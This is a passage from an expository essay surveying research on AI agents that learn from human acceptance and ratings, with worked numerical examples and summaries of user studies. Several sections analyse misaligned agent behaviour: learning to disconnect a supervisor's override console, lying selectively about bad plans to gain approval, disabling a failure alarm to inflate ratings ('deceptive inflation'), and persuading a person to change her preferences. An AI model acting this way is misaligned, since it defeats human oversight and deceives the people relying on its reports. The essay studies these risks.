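Some problems don't need this correction. If each decision stands alone, as when a doctor sees a stream of unrelated patients, adherence changes how much good the advice does but not which advice is best. Advice computed for perfect adherence also remains the best when $\theta$ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the habit. In a simulated machine-replacement problem, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet considered operators whose habit was always to wait instead of repairing. The advice remained the best for $\theta$ of 0.88 or more, and below that it lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return. With operators who repaired a machine once it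 had broken, the same advice lost at most 4.01%.

### Learning how often people follow

The designer rarely knows $\theta$ in advance. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, estimate it from the fraction of recommendations the person has followed so far. They use this estimate in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action in each state, and prove that the learned values converge to the optimal ones.

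The proof assumes that $\theta$ doesn't drift and that the person has one known, habitual action in each state. Without that known habit, her action wouldn't show whether she had followed the recommendation or her habit. Even a known habit doesn't help when the recommendation matches it. If the agent recommends greasing the bearing on a Monday and the manager greases it every Monday anyway, her doing so is no evidence that she followed the recommendation.

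In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), the agent can also "defer", which means giving no advice and letting the person act as she usually would. The model lets adherence vary with the situation and the advice, since people may follow cautious suggestions more readily than aggressive ones.

Their first algorithm is given everything except the person's adherence. It starts by assuming that she will follow all advice, computes the best policy on that assumption, and revises its estimates as it observes what she does. This optimism works because higher adherence never lowers the best achievable value, so an overestimate of adherence gives an upper bound on that value, and more data bring the bound down. To get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, the algorithm needs on the order of $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode,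 $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. A comparable general-purpose algorithm needs $H$ times as many.

Their second algorithm subtracts a penalty $\beta$ for each piece of advice. The agent then advises only when advising now, and as well as possible afterwards, is worth at least $\beta$ more than leaving the person alone for the rest of the episode. In a version of the game Flappy Bird, one simulated player chased stars and another avoided walls. The agent mostly left the star-chaser alone where there were many stars and hardly any walls, and the wall-avoider alone where there were many walls and few stars. The simulated players refused advice at random, with the probabilities the model assumes, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work for a person whose refusals follow some other pattern.

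None of these systems earns anything for acceptance itself, only for what happens after the person acts.

### Trust that rises and falls

Adherence often depends on experience. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) model adherence as depending on a person's hidden trust in the robot, as in the table-clearing experiment. In their simulation, a robot collected objects from grocery shelves while a person supervised. The robot could try to pick up an object or ask the person to do it by remote control. If the robot tried, the person could let it continue or interrupt. The team earned 3 points for a successful pick, 1 for asking for help and 0 for an interruption, and lost 4 for a failure.

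A POMDP fitted to data from 33 people represented trust as either high or low. On difficult picks, people let the robot continue with probability 0.94 when trust was high and 0.43 when it was low. A failure on an easy pick moved trust from high to low with probability 0.71. A success on a difficult pick restored it with probability 0.64, but a success on an easy pick did not restore it.

Whether the robot should ask for help depends on how much the person trusts it. The robot succeeded on 75% of difficult picks, so a pick that the person allowed was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. With interruptions included, trying a difficult pick was worth about 1.18 points with a trusting person and 0.54 with a wary one, while asking was always worth 1. Under the computed policy, which also took future trust into account, the robot tried every easy pick but tried a difficult one only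 when the estimated probability that trust was high was above about 0.73.

A robot that ignored trust used only the average value of trying a difficult pick, 1.02 points, so it never asked. In a second experiment, 18 people worked with both robots, and the median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other. The difference is clear, but the comparison robot's policy of never asking depended on an estimated advantage of only 0.02 points.

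Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that asking for help with difficult picks can rebuild trust, but the evidence for this is weaker. They estimate that a request for help moves trust from low to high with probability 0.13, with an uncertainty of 0.17. Asking would still prevent interruptions and failures even if it did not rebuild trust.

### When a supervisor replaces the agent's action

A supervisor may also overrule an agent that acts for itself. Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with a modified-action MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The adherence model is the special case

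$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \theta\, \pi(a \mid s) + (1-\theta)\, \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s).$$

Langlois and Everitt found that common algorithms respond differently to overrides. Q-learning ignores them and settles on the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. Evolution strategies, which adjust a whole policy to raise its total reward, take overrides into account. Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, ignores overrides if its updates use the next action that the policy chose, and partly accounts for them if its updates use the next action that took effect.

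Suppose an agent can run a pump fast for 10 points a day or slowly for 6, and a supervisor replaces half of the fast runs with a shutdown worth 0. Q-learning credits each reward to the action that took effect, so it still values running fast at 10. The agent keeps trying to run fast and averages 5 points a day. Evolution strategies compare total rewards, so they favor running the pump slowly, which earns 6.

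Suppose the agent can also disconnect the supervisor's console, for a one-time penalty of 2 points. Q-learning gives it no reason to do this, because the algorithm estimates future reward as if every attempt to run fast would succeed. With evolution strategies, the agent would disconnect the console, because it would regain the 2 points within a day. The version of Sarsa that looks ahead to executed actions would also disconnect the console, and if it couldn't, it would keep trying to run the pump fast. So a designer may prefer an algorithm that ignores overrides, even though it gets less reward, because an algorithm that learns about overrides can also learn to prevent them.

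The result depends on what the software records as the agent's action. When the manager is part of the environment, the agent's action is its proposal, whatever happens next. Q-learning would then record that proposing a fast run earns 5 points on average, and learn to propose a slow one instead. It would also learn that disconnecting the console earns more points.

### A person who responds to the agent's policy

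Suppose the maintenance agent learns that managers accept 93% of its polished explanations and starts using them for every plan. By the earlier scores, with 60% of plans good, accepting everything loses an average of 0.2 points per plan. A manager who works this out, and who can't tell the good plans from the bad, does best to refuse them all. Once she does, the agent's model of the environment is wrong, because the 93% was measured when she responded differently. If the agent goes back to checkable explanations, she may start reading them again, and the acceptance rates will change once more.

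A fixed transition function can't describe a manager who reasons like this, so an assistance game treats her and the agent as separate decision-makers. In the version Laidlaw and colleagues use, a random draw at the start sets a goal $g$, which only the person sees. At each step, the person chooses an action $a^H$ and the assistant chooses an action $a^R$, and both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; g)$. The person's policy can depend on $g$, but the assistant's can depend only on the history of states and actions, so the assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does. The solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive, because the reward depends on the person's actual goal, not her feedback.

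The assistant can still misread the person if it is wrong about her policy. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, and only the person knows which. Two blocks remain, and the person places the first. For shape A, both blocks go on the side. For shape B, one goes on the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

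The person puts her block on the side. A "literal" robot assumes that she is just building, without thinking about how the robot will read her move. If she wanted A, she would certainly have done this, and if she wanted B, she would have done it half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A was $b$, it is now

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This stays below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. In that case, the robot puts its own block on top, and a person who wants A has no move that prevents it. The paper calls this limit an inference ceiling.

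A "pragmatic" robot assumes that the person chooses her move to guide it. If she wanted B, she could put her block on top, which is just as good for building B and rules out A. So if she puts it on the side, the robot concludes that she wants A, however unlikely A seemed before.

The payoffs below follow from the paper's example if the initial probability of A is 0.2. Each payoff is the average number of points that a robot and person would earn together, out of a possible 2.

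| | Person just builds | Person signals her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot does better than the literal robot with someone who signals, but worse with someone who doesn't, because half the time it mistakes an ordinary step towards B for a signal that she wants A. The paper's answer is that the pragmatic robot gives the person more control, since she can get either shape once she knows the convention. The method requires each goal to have its own action that the person can choose without giving anything up, and the robot becomes certain after one move only if the person is perfectly rational.

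Laidlaw and colleagues made a much larger game, a Minecraft task with more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, solvable by holding the person's policy fixed. They trained the assistant with a simulated builder that combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 building sessions. Real participants, who were free to adapt, then needed significantly fewer building actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as when it removed the remaining misplaced blocks after someone broke one or two.

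An assistant trained with a fixed model of a person can help people who don't behave exactly like the model. House-building is a favourable case because most of a builder's actions directly show what she wants. She also has little reason to behave strategically towards the assistant, unlike a manager who suspects that an agent is trying to win her approval.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks, to give it a clearer signal. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from acting so that it can act instead.

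### When both sides learn

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let both sides learn over $T$ rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference $g_t$ and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The researchers measure success by assistance regret,

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; g_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; g_t).$$

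The first sum is the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, and the second is the total reward the two received. The fraction $\alpha$ sets how much of that best total they have to match.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for both players with $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human signal a change of plan through her actions, the bound improves to about $\sqrt{T}$. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger $\alpha$ in general, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

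The construction works because the human changes plans rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. If both changed quickly, each would be learning about a version of the other that no longer existed. A company could encourage such stability by having managers keep the same standard for approving plans for several months. But the guarantee assumes the human follows a specified algorithm, which no manager will do exactly. It also assumes the assistant sees the shared reward after every round, while a maintenance agent that sees only signatures gets much less information.

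Preferences may change from round to round in this model, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot affect it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report fundamental limits on learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Those limits matter for an agent whose advice changes what people want.

### When the agent changes what the person wants

Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this directly. In their dynamic-reward MDP, the person's wants $g$ are part of what changes. An action can alter both the world and the person, through a transition function $T(s', g' \mid s, g, a)$, and each $g$ comes with its own reward function $R_g$. The difficulty appears when the designer tries to add up the rewards over time:

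$$\sum_t R_{?}(s_t, a_t).$$

The question mark could stand for what the person wants at the start, at the end or at each moment along the way. These are all the same in an ordinary MDP, but here they can favour opposite policies.

Suppose a manager likes to inspect her pumps in person. The agent can leave her routine alone, or it can gradually persuade her that a glance at a dashboard is enough. The weekly scores below are invented.

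| | By her present wants | By the wants she would have after persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her routine alone | 5 | 4 |
| Persuade her | 2 | 9 |

If the agent counts only her present wants, it should leave her alone, which scores 5, rather than persuade her, which scores 2. If it counts whatever she wants at the time, it should persuade her, because that soon scores 9 a week, while leaving her alone still scores 5 because her wants don't change. She may sincerely accept the agent's plans either way, so her acceptance can't show which policy was right.

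A training course could produce the same scores. A manager who finds vibration analysis tedious might give a week of it 2 points today and 9 once she understands it. Most people would welcome the course but object to an agent that talked her out of inspections for its own convenience. The two cases look the same in the table because it leaves out how her preferences changed, including whether what she was told was true.

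Carroll and colleagues argue that designers who assume fixed preferences still make this choice implicitly, and that their methods can reward a system for influencing people in ways those people wouldn't want. The paper compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences change. Each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a straightforward solution may not exist, but they don't prove that no good definition exists.

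One reply is to hold the agent to what the person wanted at the start. This rules out the persuasion, but it also rules out the training course and ties the manager to views she may have outgrown. Applying Armstrong and colleagues' idea of an "uninfluenceable" learning process to wants leads to the same reply. The agent can't alter what she wanted on the first day, so that can serve as a fixed target, but someone still has to decide that the first day is the right one.

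A designer could instead use the wants that the person would have developed without the agent. This allows for ordinary growth. But nobody can observe those wants, so the designer has to estimate them. People's wants can also change for the worse without an agent.

A stricter rule would allow only policies at least as good as doing nothing by every set of wants she might come to have. It blocks the persuasion, which scores 2 by her present wants, against 5 for doing nothing, and it blocks the course for the same reason. This rule may allow the agent to do very little. Shortening the period over which the agent plans can weaken its incentive to change people, but Carroll and colleagues regard this as only a partial remedy.

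In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue instead that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A maintenance agent might then have a duty to report faults honestly and leave the inspection routine to the manager. This gives the agent a target that doesn't change with one manager's preferences. But people still have to agree on the standards, and an agent that talks to all of them could influence that agreement too.

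The problem is also smaller for questions of fact than for questions of preference. A manager's preferences don't affect whether a bearing is worn, so an explanation that misstates its condition is false even if her preferences change. But her preferences do determine how much a day of smooth running is worth compared with a crew's time, so her approval on that question may partly reflect what the agent has taught her to want.

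## When does learning from acceptance produce accurate explanations?

Suppose that a designer rewards the maintenance agent for acceptances and nothing else, and that training works perfectly. In each situation, the agent will give whichever explanation makes the manager most likely to accept. It will be reliably accurate only if, in each situation, the most acceptable explanation available to it is an accurate one. If $E$ is the set of explanations it can give for a plan $p$, and $E_{\text{acc}}$ contains the accurate ones, the condition is

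$$\max_{e \in E_{\text{acc}}} \pi_H(\text{accept} \mid h, p, e, z(w)) \;>\; \max_{e \in E \setminus E_{\text{acc}}} \pi_H(\text{accept} \mid h, p, e, z(w)).$$

If the two sides are equal, the agent has no reason to prefer the accurate explanation. Ties are likely for faithfulness, because the manager can have the pump opened to check the bearing but usually can't see why the agent chose the plan.

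The condition has to hold in each situation, not just on average. Suppose that 80% of plans are good and the agent knows which ones. The manager accepts 85% of good plans and 30% of bad ones when the explanation is accurate, and 70% of both when it is false. An agent that had to give the same kind of explanation every time would give accurate ones, because its acceptance rate would be 74% with accurate explanations and 70% with false ones. An agent that can choose each time will explain the good plans accurately and lie about all the bad ones, which gives it an acceptance rate of 82%.

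This version of the condition also leaves out future consequences. An agent that plans far enough ahead will consider the trust it could lose, but only for falsehoods the manager is likely to discover.

A designer can try to meet the condition by removing inaccurate explanations from the agent's options or by relying on people to reject them. Ardent, a system that learns from acceptance, does some of both.

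### Learning which explanations persuade

*Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) introduces Ardent, which is designed for decisions where a model gives advice and a person makes the final decision. The person states an intended answer, and then the model recommends one. If they disagree, Ardent shows explanations of the recommendation one at a time until the person settles on a final answer. In one example, a participant thought a blurry image showed a ginger cat, but the model classified it as a frog. Ardent showed the most similar image from the model's training data, which was a frog, and the participant began to think the model might be right.

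Ardent assumes that the person starts with a belief $b_1(a)$ about how likely each answer $a$ is to be correct. After the $t$-th explanation $e_t$ in case $x$, the belief becomes

$$b_{t+1}(a) \propto b_t(a)\, q(e_t, x, a),$$

where $q(e_t, x, a)$ is how likely the person thinks such an explanation would be if $a$ were correct. (The published formula has an extra factor of $t$, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.) If someone is undecided between two answers and sees an explanation that seems ten times as likely under the first, the belief in the first answer rises from 50% to 91%. The person then picks an answer with the probabilities given by the final belief.

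The values of $q$ describe what the explanation suggests to the person, who may be wrong, so a misleading explanation can have a high $q$ for the wrong answer.

Chan and colleagues want the explanations to persuade a person who is wrong and to expose a nonsensical recommendation to a person who is right. The formal objective covers only persuasion, because it counts how often the person's final answer matches the model's recommendation, and Ardent receives no information about which answers were correct.

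Ardent also starts with $q$ unknown and can't observe it directly, so it uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing experiment against exploiting what already works. It keeps a large collection of guesses about $q$, called particles, each with a weight. For each new case, it draws one guess at random, in proportion to the weights, and treats it as true. It shows the explanation with the highest $q$ for the recommended answer first, then the next highest, and so on. Once the person has answered, it shifts weight towards the guesses that made this answer likely. The guesses differ widely at first, so Ardent tries many orders. As they converge, it settles on what works for that person. In simulations, about 1,000 particles were enough to outperform a random order reliably.

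### The study with people

Chan and colleagues tested Ardent with 32 volunteers from their own institution. The volunteers classified 70 small, blurry images, chosen to include many that people or neural networks get wrong. Five methods supplied the explanations. Two highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced the model, two showed similar images, and one searched for the smallest patch that would change the prediction if covered.

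People alone were right 72.5% of the time, and the model alone 50%. With the model's advice and explanations in random order, people reached 76.1%. With Ardent they reached 83.4%, and they looked at 31.4% fewer explanations than the random-order group. In a third group, each participant saw only the type of explanation they had picked as their favourite beforehand. That group scored 75.7%, so the explanations people said they liked weren't the ones that helped them most.

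This is a good result for learning from acceptance. The model was wrong on half the images, so if Ardent had only made people agree with it, accuracy would have fallen towards 50%. Participants must have changed their minds mostly when the model was right. They were well placed to do so because they could compare each explanation with the image. But each group had only about eleven people, and the reported accuracy is an overall figure, so we can't tell how often Ardent led someone to drop a correct answer. The study also measured the accuracy of people's decisions, not of the explanations.

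### What the simulation assumes

Chan and colleagues' simulation shows more clearly how much the good result depends on people resisting bad advice. In the simulation, a clinician decides whether to treat two kinds of patients. The first kind are usually healthy and need no treatment, and the clinician gets 90% of these cases right while the model gets 50%. The second kind are susceptible to a disease and need treatment, and here the clinician gets 50% right while the model gets 90%.

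With two possible answers, the clinician and the model disagree only when exactly one of them is right. Let $c_{HM}$ be the share of cases where both are right, $c_H$ the share where only the clinician is, and $c_M$ the share where only the model is. If the model wins the argument with probability $s_+$ when it is right and $s_-$ when it is wrong, the final accuracy is

$$c_{HM} + c_M\, s_+ + c_H\,(1 - s_-).$$

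Ardent's objective rewards it for raising both $s_+$ and $s_-$, but accuracy improves only with the first.

In the simulation, $s_-$ is zero by assumption, so no explanation can talk the clinician out of a correct answer. Only one explanation affects the clinician, and it can only make treatment seem more likely to be right for a susceptible patient, which is true. The last row of the following table drops the assumption that $s_-$ is zero and has the model persuade the clinician whenever they disagree. That row is a new calculation that isn't in the paper.

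| | Usually healthy | Susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 90% | 50% |
| Model alone | 50% | 90% |
| With Ardent, as simulated | 90% | 95% |
| With persuasion that always succeeds | 50% | 90% |

The 95% leaves out only the cases where both the clinician and the model are wrong (0.5 × 0.1). If persuasion always succeeds, the clinician's own knowledge stops mattering and accuracy falls to the model's. This would still count as an improvement by Ardent's own measure, because for the usually healthy patients, agreement between clinician and model would rise from 50% to 100%, even as accuracy fell from 90% to 50%.

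Real people are somewhere between these extremes. Nothing in the objective keeps $s_-$ low, so its value depends on the person and on what the system can show them.

### A fixed menu of explanations

As a safeguard, Chan and colleagues limit Ardent to established explanation methods. It can't compose its own arguments, so it can't invent a feature that isn't in the image. In terms of the condition, they have tried to shrink $E$ until little of it lies outside $E_{\text{acc}}$.

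This rules out the crudest lies, but an agent can still choose selectively from a menu. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, a position paper by Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), points out that a single decision often has several technically correct explanations. In one example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that a higher income, ten more years in the same job and a much smaller loan would have led to approval. It withholds another correct explanation, that a man would have got the loan. In another, a carmaker blames an accident on road conditions, which did contribute, and leaves out the car's delayed braking.

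Ardent has no such motive, but searching for persuasive explanations can have a similar effect. Suppose that each of five methods has a 50% chance of producing a convincing explanation when the model is right and a 20% chance when it is wrong, independently of the others. If a person sees one explanation and finds it convincing, she has fairly good evidence that the model is right, because she is 2.5 times as likely to be convinced when it is right as when it is wrong. If the system instead tries the methods in turn until one convinces her, she will be convinced 97% of the time when the model is right and 67% of the time when it is wrong, a ratio of only 1.4. Her acceptance is then weaker evidence, even if each explanation is an honest output of its method.

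Some outputs are also wrong about the model. Martens and colleagues note that the approximate form of SHAP, a widely used explanation method, can identify different features as important when run twice on the same decision. An agent that learns from acceptance would have no reason to avoid such a method if people found its output convincing.

### Tone, detail and format

*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis et al., 2026) describes COMPASS, which chooses how to present an explanation and leaves the content to a language model. In the paper's main example, three robots and a human worker do jobs such as laying foundations and installing wiring across ten rooms of a construction site. A planning program works out who does what, and a language model explains the plan to whoever asks. COMPASS fills in three blanks in the language model's instructions, which set the explanation's length (long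 or short), style (technical or casual) and layout (a step-by-step list, a paragraph or bullet points).

COMPASS makes these choices with a POMDP. The hidden state is the user's attention and understanding, each at a level such as low, medium or high, and the observations are a separate neural network's predictions of those levels. For each type of user (AI expert, domain expert or non-expert), the model contains the probability of every combination of true and predicted level, so COMPASS can allow for the predictor's mistakes. Vázquez and colleagues assume that such a predictor is available and did not build one. Each run of the POMDP covers a single explanation.

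The reward for each choice comes from past acceptances. If users of a given type have accepted $n_+$ explanations with a certain option and rejected $n_-$, COMPASS estimates the acceptance probability $r$ and converts it into a utility:

$$r = \frac{n_+ + 1}{n_+ + n_- + 2}, \qquad \text{utility} = 5 + 15\,\kappa\, r^{0.88}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is 1 if the option suits the user's mental state, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it doesn't. The exponent comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses. It makes an improvement count slightly more when acceptance is low.

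In the paper's worked scenario, AI experts have accepted 29 explanations in paragraph form and rejected 8. With $\kappa = 1$, $r$ is 30/39, or 0.77, and the utility is 16.9. Later the counts reach 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, so $r$ falls to 0.38 and the utility to 11.3, and COMPASS switches to step-by-step lists.

The state, observations and reward in COMPASS don't represent whether an explanation is accurate, so COMPASS would assign the same value to a clear list and a misleading paragraph if they had the same record of acceptances.

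The level of detail can greatly affect an explanation's accuracy, even if tone and format seem not to. The construction plans need only a 95% chance of success, and a short summary may leave out the chance of failure, which can be as high as 5%. In the same scenario, COMPASS predicts that an expert is tired at the end of a long day and switches to a shorter explanation. This may suit the expert, but a tired expert is also less likely to notice what is missing.

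### Did anyone check the explanations?

Vázquez and colleagues studied 32 people: 15 AI experts, 13 non-experts and 4 domain experts from finance and management. Each person rated the detail, tone and format of one explanation, chose their preferred settings, and rated a second explanation written to match. Participants stated their preferences directly, so COMPASS did not learn them from acceptances and the study did not test the learning loop.

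For the construction plan, 21 of the AI experts' 45 ratings went up and 10 went down. Of the non-experts' 39 ratings, 16 went up and 13 went down. Of the domain experts' 12 ratings, three went up and seven went down, but almost all of the domain experts reported that the second explanation had helped them understand the plan better. There were only four domain experts, so this may be noise, but it illustrates that someone can like an explanation less and still feel better informed by it.

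That understanding was self-reported, and nobody tested it against the plan. The researchers did inspect the files that the language models had prepared for the planner, and found that these preserved the information in the problem descriptions. They acknowledge that language models sometimes make things up, but they don't report comparing the finished explanations with the plans.

One of their results suggests such a comparison would have been useful. Files written by DeepSeek-V3.2 led to feasible plans for all 20 versions of the construction problem, while files by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for only 4 each. Vázquez and colleagues attribute the failures to incomplete descriptions, such as one where nobody on the site could do the finishing work. If so, it isn't clear how DeepSeek's file for the same problem could yield a feasible plan unless it added something missing from the description.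 People might have readily accepted a casual, well-formatted explanation of that plan.

Researchers can test understanding against a right answer. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed 70 people videos of an agent in a simple video game failing to make coffee because the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Some participants also saw generated images of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. All participants then had to identify the object and what had happened to it from 16 possible combinations. Singh and colleagues report that the images significantly improved people's understanding. They measured satisfaction and trust in separate questionnaires, so an explanation that people liked but learned nothing from would not have scored well on understanding.

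### Do people accept more when the advice is right?

Ardent and COMPASS both rely largely on people to reject bad explanations. Researchers who study decision aids have long asked whether people can do this. In the classic study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 people worked with an AI on one of three tasks. They judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. Unlike most earlier researchers, Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the exam, so a person couldn't get the best score just by following the AI.

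Advice helped on all three tasks, but adding an explanation to the AI's recommendation and stated confidence brought no significant improvement. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence alone and 88% with an explanation added. On both the beer reviews and the exam, explanations for the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

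The exam explanations were a demanding test because wrong recommendations came with arguments as well made as those for right ones. No automatic method was good enough at the time, so one of the researchers wrote an argument for every answer option, right or wrong, in the same concise style. An agent that had learned to argue well for anything would support its wrong recommendations in much the same way.

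The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about these, its explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people working alone, so participants may have learned to rely on the AI less. This fits the Ardent study, where people could also check the answer themselves.

These results predate modern chatbots, but a preregistered experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found something similar with GPT-5.1. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Each person saw the AI's verdicts on 16 listings, which the researchers chose so that the verdicts were right 75% of the time according to three car experts. Half the participants also got a written explanation.

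| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People follow right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| People override wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Probability that the advice is right, if followed | 78% | 78% |

Participants followed right advice significantly more often, and the small drop in how often they overrode wrong advice was within the range of chance. The last row applies Bayes' rule to the other two. The advice has a 75% chance of being right before anyone responds, and knowing that a person followed it raises that to only 78%, with or without an explanation. An agent that treated acceptance as evidence would have learned very little from these participants.

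The explanations still improved decisions, by about 2.9 percentage points, because most of the advice was right. If people had reacted the same way to advice that was right only half the time, the gain would have been 1.2 points.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a more detailed display, with one verdict based on the car's photographs and another on its specifications. With this display, people followed right advice more often (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). If the advice had been right half the time, the same reactions would have made people less accurate. People followed the advice more when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the verdicts disagreed, the display made no difference. An agent that maximised acceptance would therefore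 learn to show people the agreements and have no reason to mention the disagreements. Mishra and colleagues instead recommend showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict.

What misleads people also varies from person to person. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people gave an answer, saw a different one from an AI and could then switch. Among people with no experience of AI who had started with the correct answer, 73.3% switched to the wrong one when it came with a text explanation. People with AI experience were more often misled by bar charts, and switched 59.0% of the time. A system like Ardent, which learns what works on each individual, could learn this difference as easily as any other.

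### A case where explanations helped people catch errors

The evidence is mixed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used LSAT questions, with explanations written by a language model. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, people who saw these explanations agreed with the AI more often when it was right (89.2% against 62.5%) and answered correctly more often when it was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%). Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, against 48.5% with the answer alone. Explanations by human experts helped less, with an overall accuracy of 55.5%.

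Explanations exposed errors here but hid them in Bansal and colleagues' version of the task. This may be because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning, and a language model that argues for a wrong answer tends to leave a visible gap. In Bansal and colleagues' study, a person wrote the explanations and tried to argue well for each option. If that is the reason, the explanations helped here because the language model had not learned to hide the flaws in its arguments, and training on acceptance would reward it for hiding them. Neither study tested this.

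Together, the experiments suggest that people reject bad explanations when they can check the answer from what they are shown, as with a blurry image or an obviously hostile book review. Most of the used-car buyers couldn't tell what the car was worth from its photographs and specifications.

### When the person sees only part of what happened

Sometimes a person can't check because she never sees the relevant events. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when an agent learns from people who see only some of what it did. In one example, an agent installs software on a computer and the user judges it by the log. The agent can discard the error messages, so the log doesn't show that an attempt failed. A user who sees a log with no errors will rate the agent more highly than one who sees an error.

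Lang and colleagues assume that the person forms a belief about what probably happened, given what she saw, and rates the agent accordingly. Let $J$ be the true average value of the agent's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value as she perceives it. The two are related by

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \mathbb{E}[\text{overestimation}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{underestimation}].$$

An agent that maximises a human evaluator's ratings maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. It can do this by working better, but also by making the evaluator overestimate bad work or stop underestimating good work.

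Suppose the water company's pump has an alarm that sounds after a failed repair, and 60% of repairs succeed. A success is worth 1 point and a failure is worth 0. If the agent leaves the alarm alone, the manager sees what happened and her average rating is 0.6. If it disables the alarm, every repair ends in silence, which she takes to mean a 90% chance of success. Her average rating rises to 0.9, although the repairs are no better. She overrates each failure by 0.9 and underrates each success by 0.1 (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.9). Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

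The agent may also do too much to justify its work, even when its account is honest, a problem called overjustification. Suppose a repair has worked, but the manager has only a brief note about it and rates it at 0.7. A forty-page report would make her certain that the repair had worked. If preparing the report reduces the true value from 1 to 0.9 and she accounts for that, her rating rises to 0.9. Every page of the report may be accurate, which meets the condition for accurate explanations, but the company is still worse off.

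Lang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a policy that earns the best ratings but isn't truly the best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best policy. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the person sees.

The manager misinterprets the alarm's silence only because she doesn't know what the agent does. If she knew that it always disabled the alarm, she would take silence to mean a 60% chance of success, and the agent would gain nothing by disabling it. More generally, $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ whenever her beliefs correctly account for the agent's policy. But training changes the policy, so she would have to update her beliefs as it changes.

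A designer could instead build what the person sees and believes into the learning algorithm, so that it interprets a good rating after a silent repair cautiously. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true value of every outcome, up to a constant. In other cases, several sets of values fit the feedback equally well. If successful and failed repairs always look the same to the manager, the algorithm cannot learn from any number of her ratings how much worse she would consider a failure.

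## What have language models learned when trained on what people approve?

Ardent and COMPASS choose among explanations that another program has produced. A language model writes its own, so its set of possible explanations $E$ includes almost any text, true or false. Developers have trained such models on annotators' verdicts, users' thumb and heart reactions, and programmers' keystrokes. To tell whether this training made explanations more accurate or only more convincing, a researcher needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Some experiments have one, but the companies' accounts of their products mostly don't, so they show how the output changed and rarely whether it became less true.

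### More approval for the same number of right answers

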